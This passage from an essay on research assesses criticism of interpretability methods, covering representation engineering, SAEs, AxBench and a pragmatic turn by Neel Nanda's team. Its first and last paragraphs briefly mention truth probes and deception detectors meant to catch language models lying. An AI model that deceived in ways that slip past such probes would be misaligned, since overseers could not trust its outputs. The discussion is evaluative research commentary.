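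In their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, much as probes and steering vectors do, so their criticism isn't an argument against probing and steering. Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering, and they write that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. But they don't hold it to the standard they set for the other approaches. Truth probes that fail on a new kind of lie have the same weakness as the BERT neuron whose meaning changed on new data. Hendrycks and Hiscott also chose their examples to show failure, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of results failed.

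Talk of a crisis is arguably overdone. Interpretability researchers may worry about their methods in public more than other AI researchers do. In post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, some papers also reported that supposed breakthroughs came from test questions in the training data, or added little to what the model could already do. Other papers reported the opposite. Post-training researchers carried on without declaring a crisis. If that comparison is right, the number of critical papers is a bad measure of how unreliable a field is. The comparison doesn't make the criticised results any more reliable, though, and comparing the two fields properly would require replicating a random sample of papers from each.

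Who publishes a result may also matter more than where it is published. Interest in SAEs grew quickly after Anthropic's 2024 demonstration on Claude 3 Sonnet, which didn't compare steering with an ordinary prompt. One complaint is that negative tests of SAEs had little influence until people at the leading laboratories also expressed doubts. This is an impression, and it would be hard to test because those doubts and the negative results appeared at around the same time. Benchmarks such as AxBench could help unknown teams, because a good score can draw attention to their methods, but researchers may then spend their time improving scores on old tasks.

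Some interpretability researchers have since changed course. In a post on December 1, 2025, a team led by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper on the difficulty of testing deception detectors, argued that the original plan for mechanistic interpretability hadn't done enough for its near-term goals and called for a more pragmatic approach. The team partly agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott, but its post doesn't show that the original plan was hopeless. Completely reverse-engineering a large model is very ambitious, and the team had given it only about four years. If the purpose is safety, though, it makes sense to work on smaller results that could help sooner.
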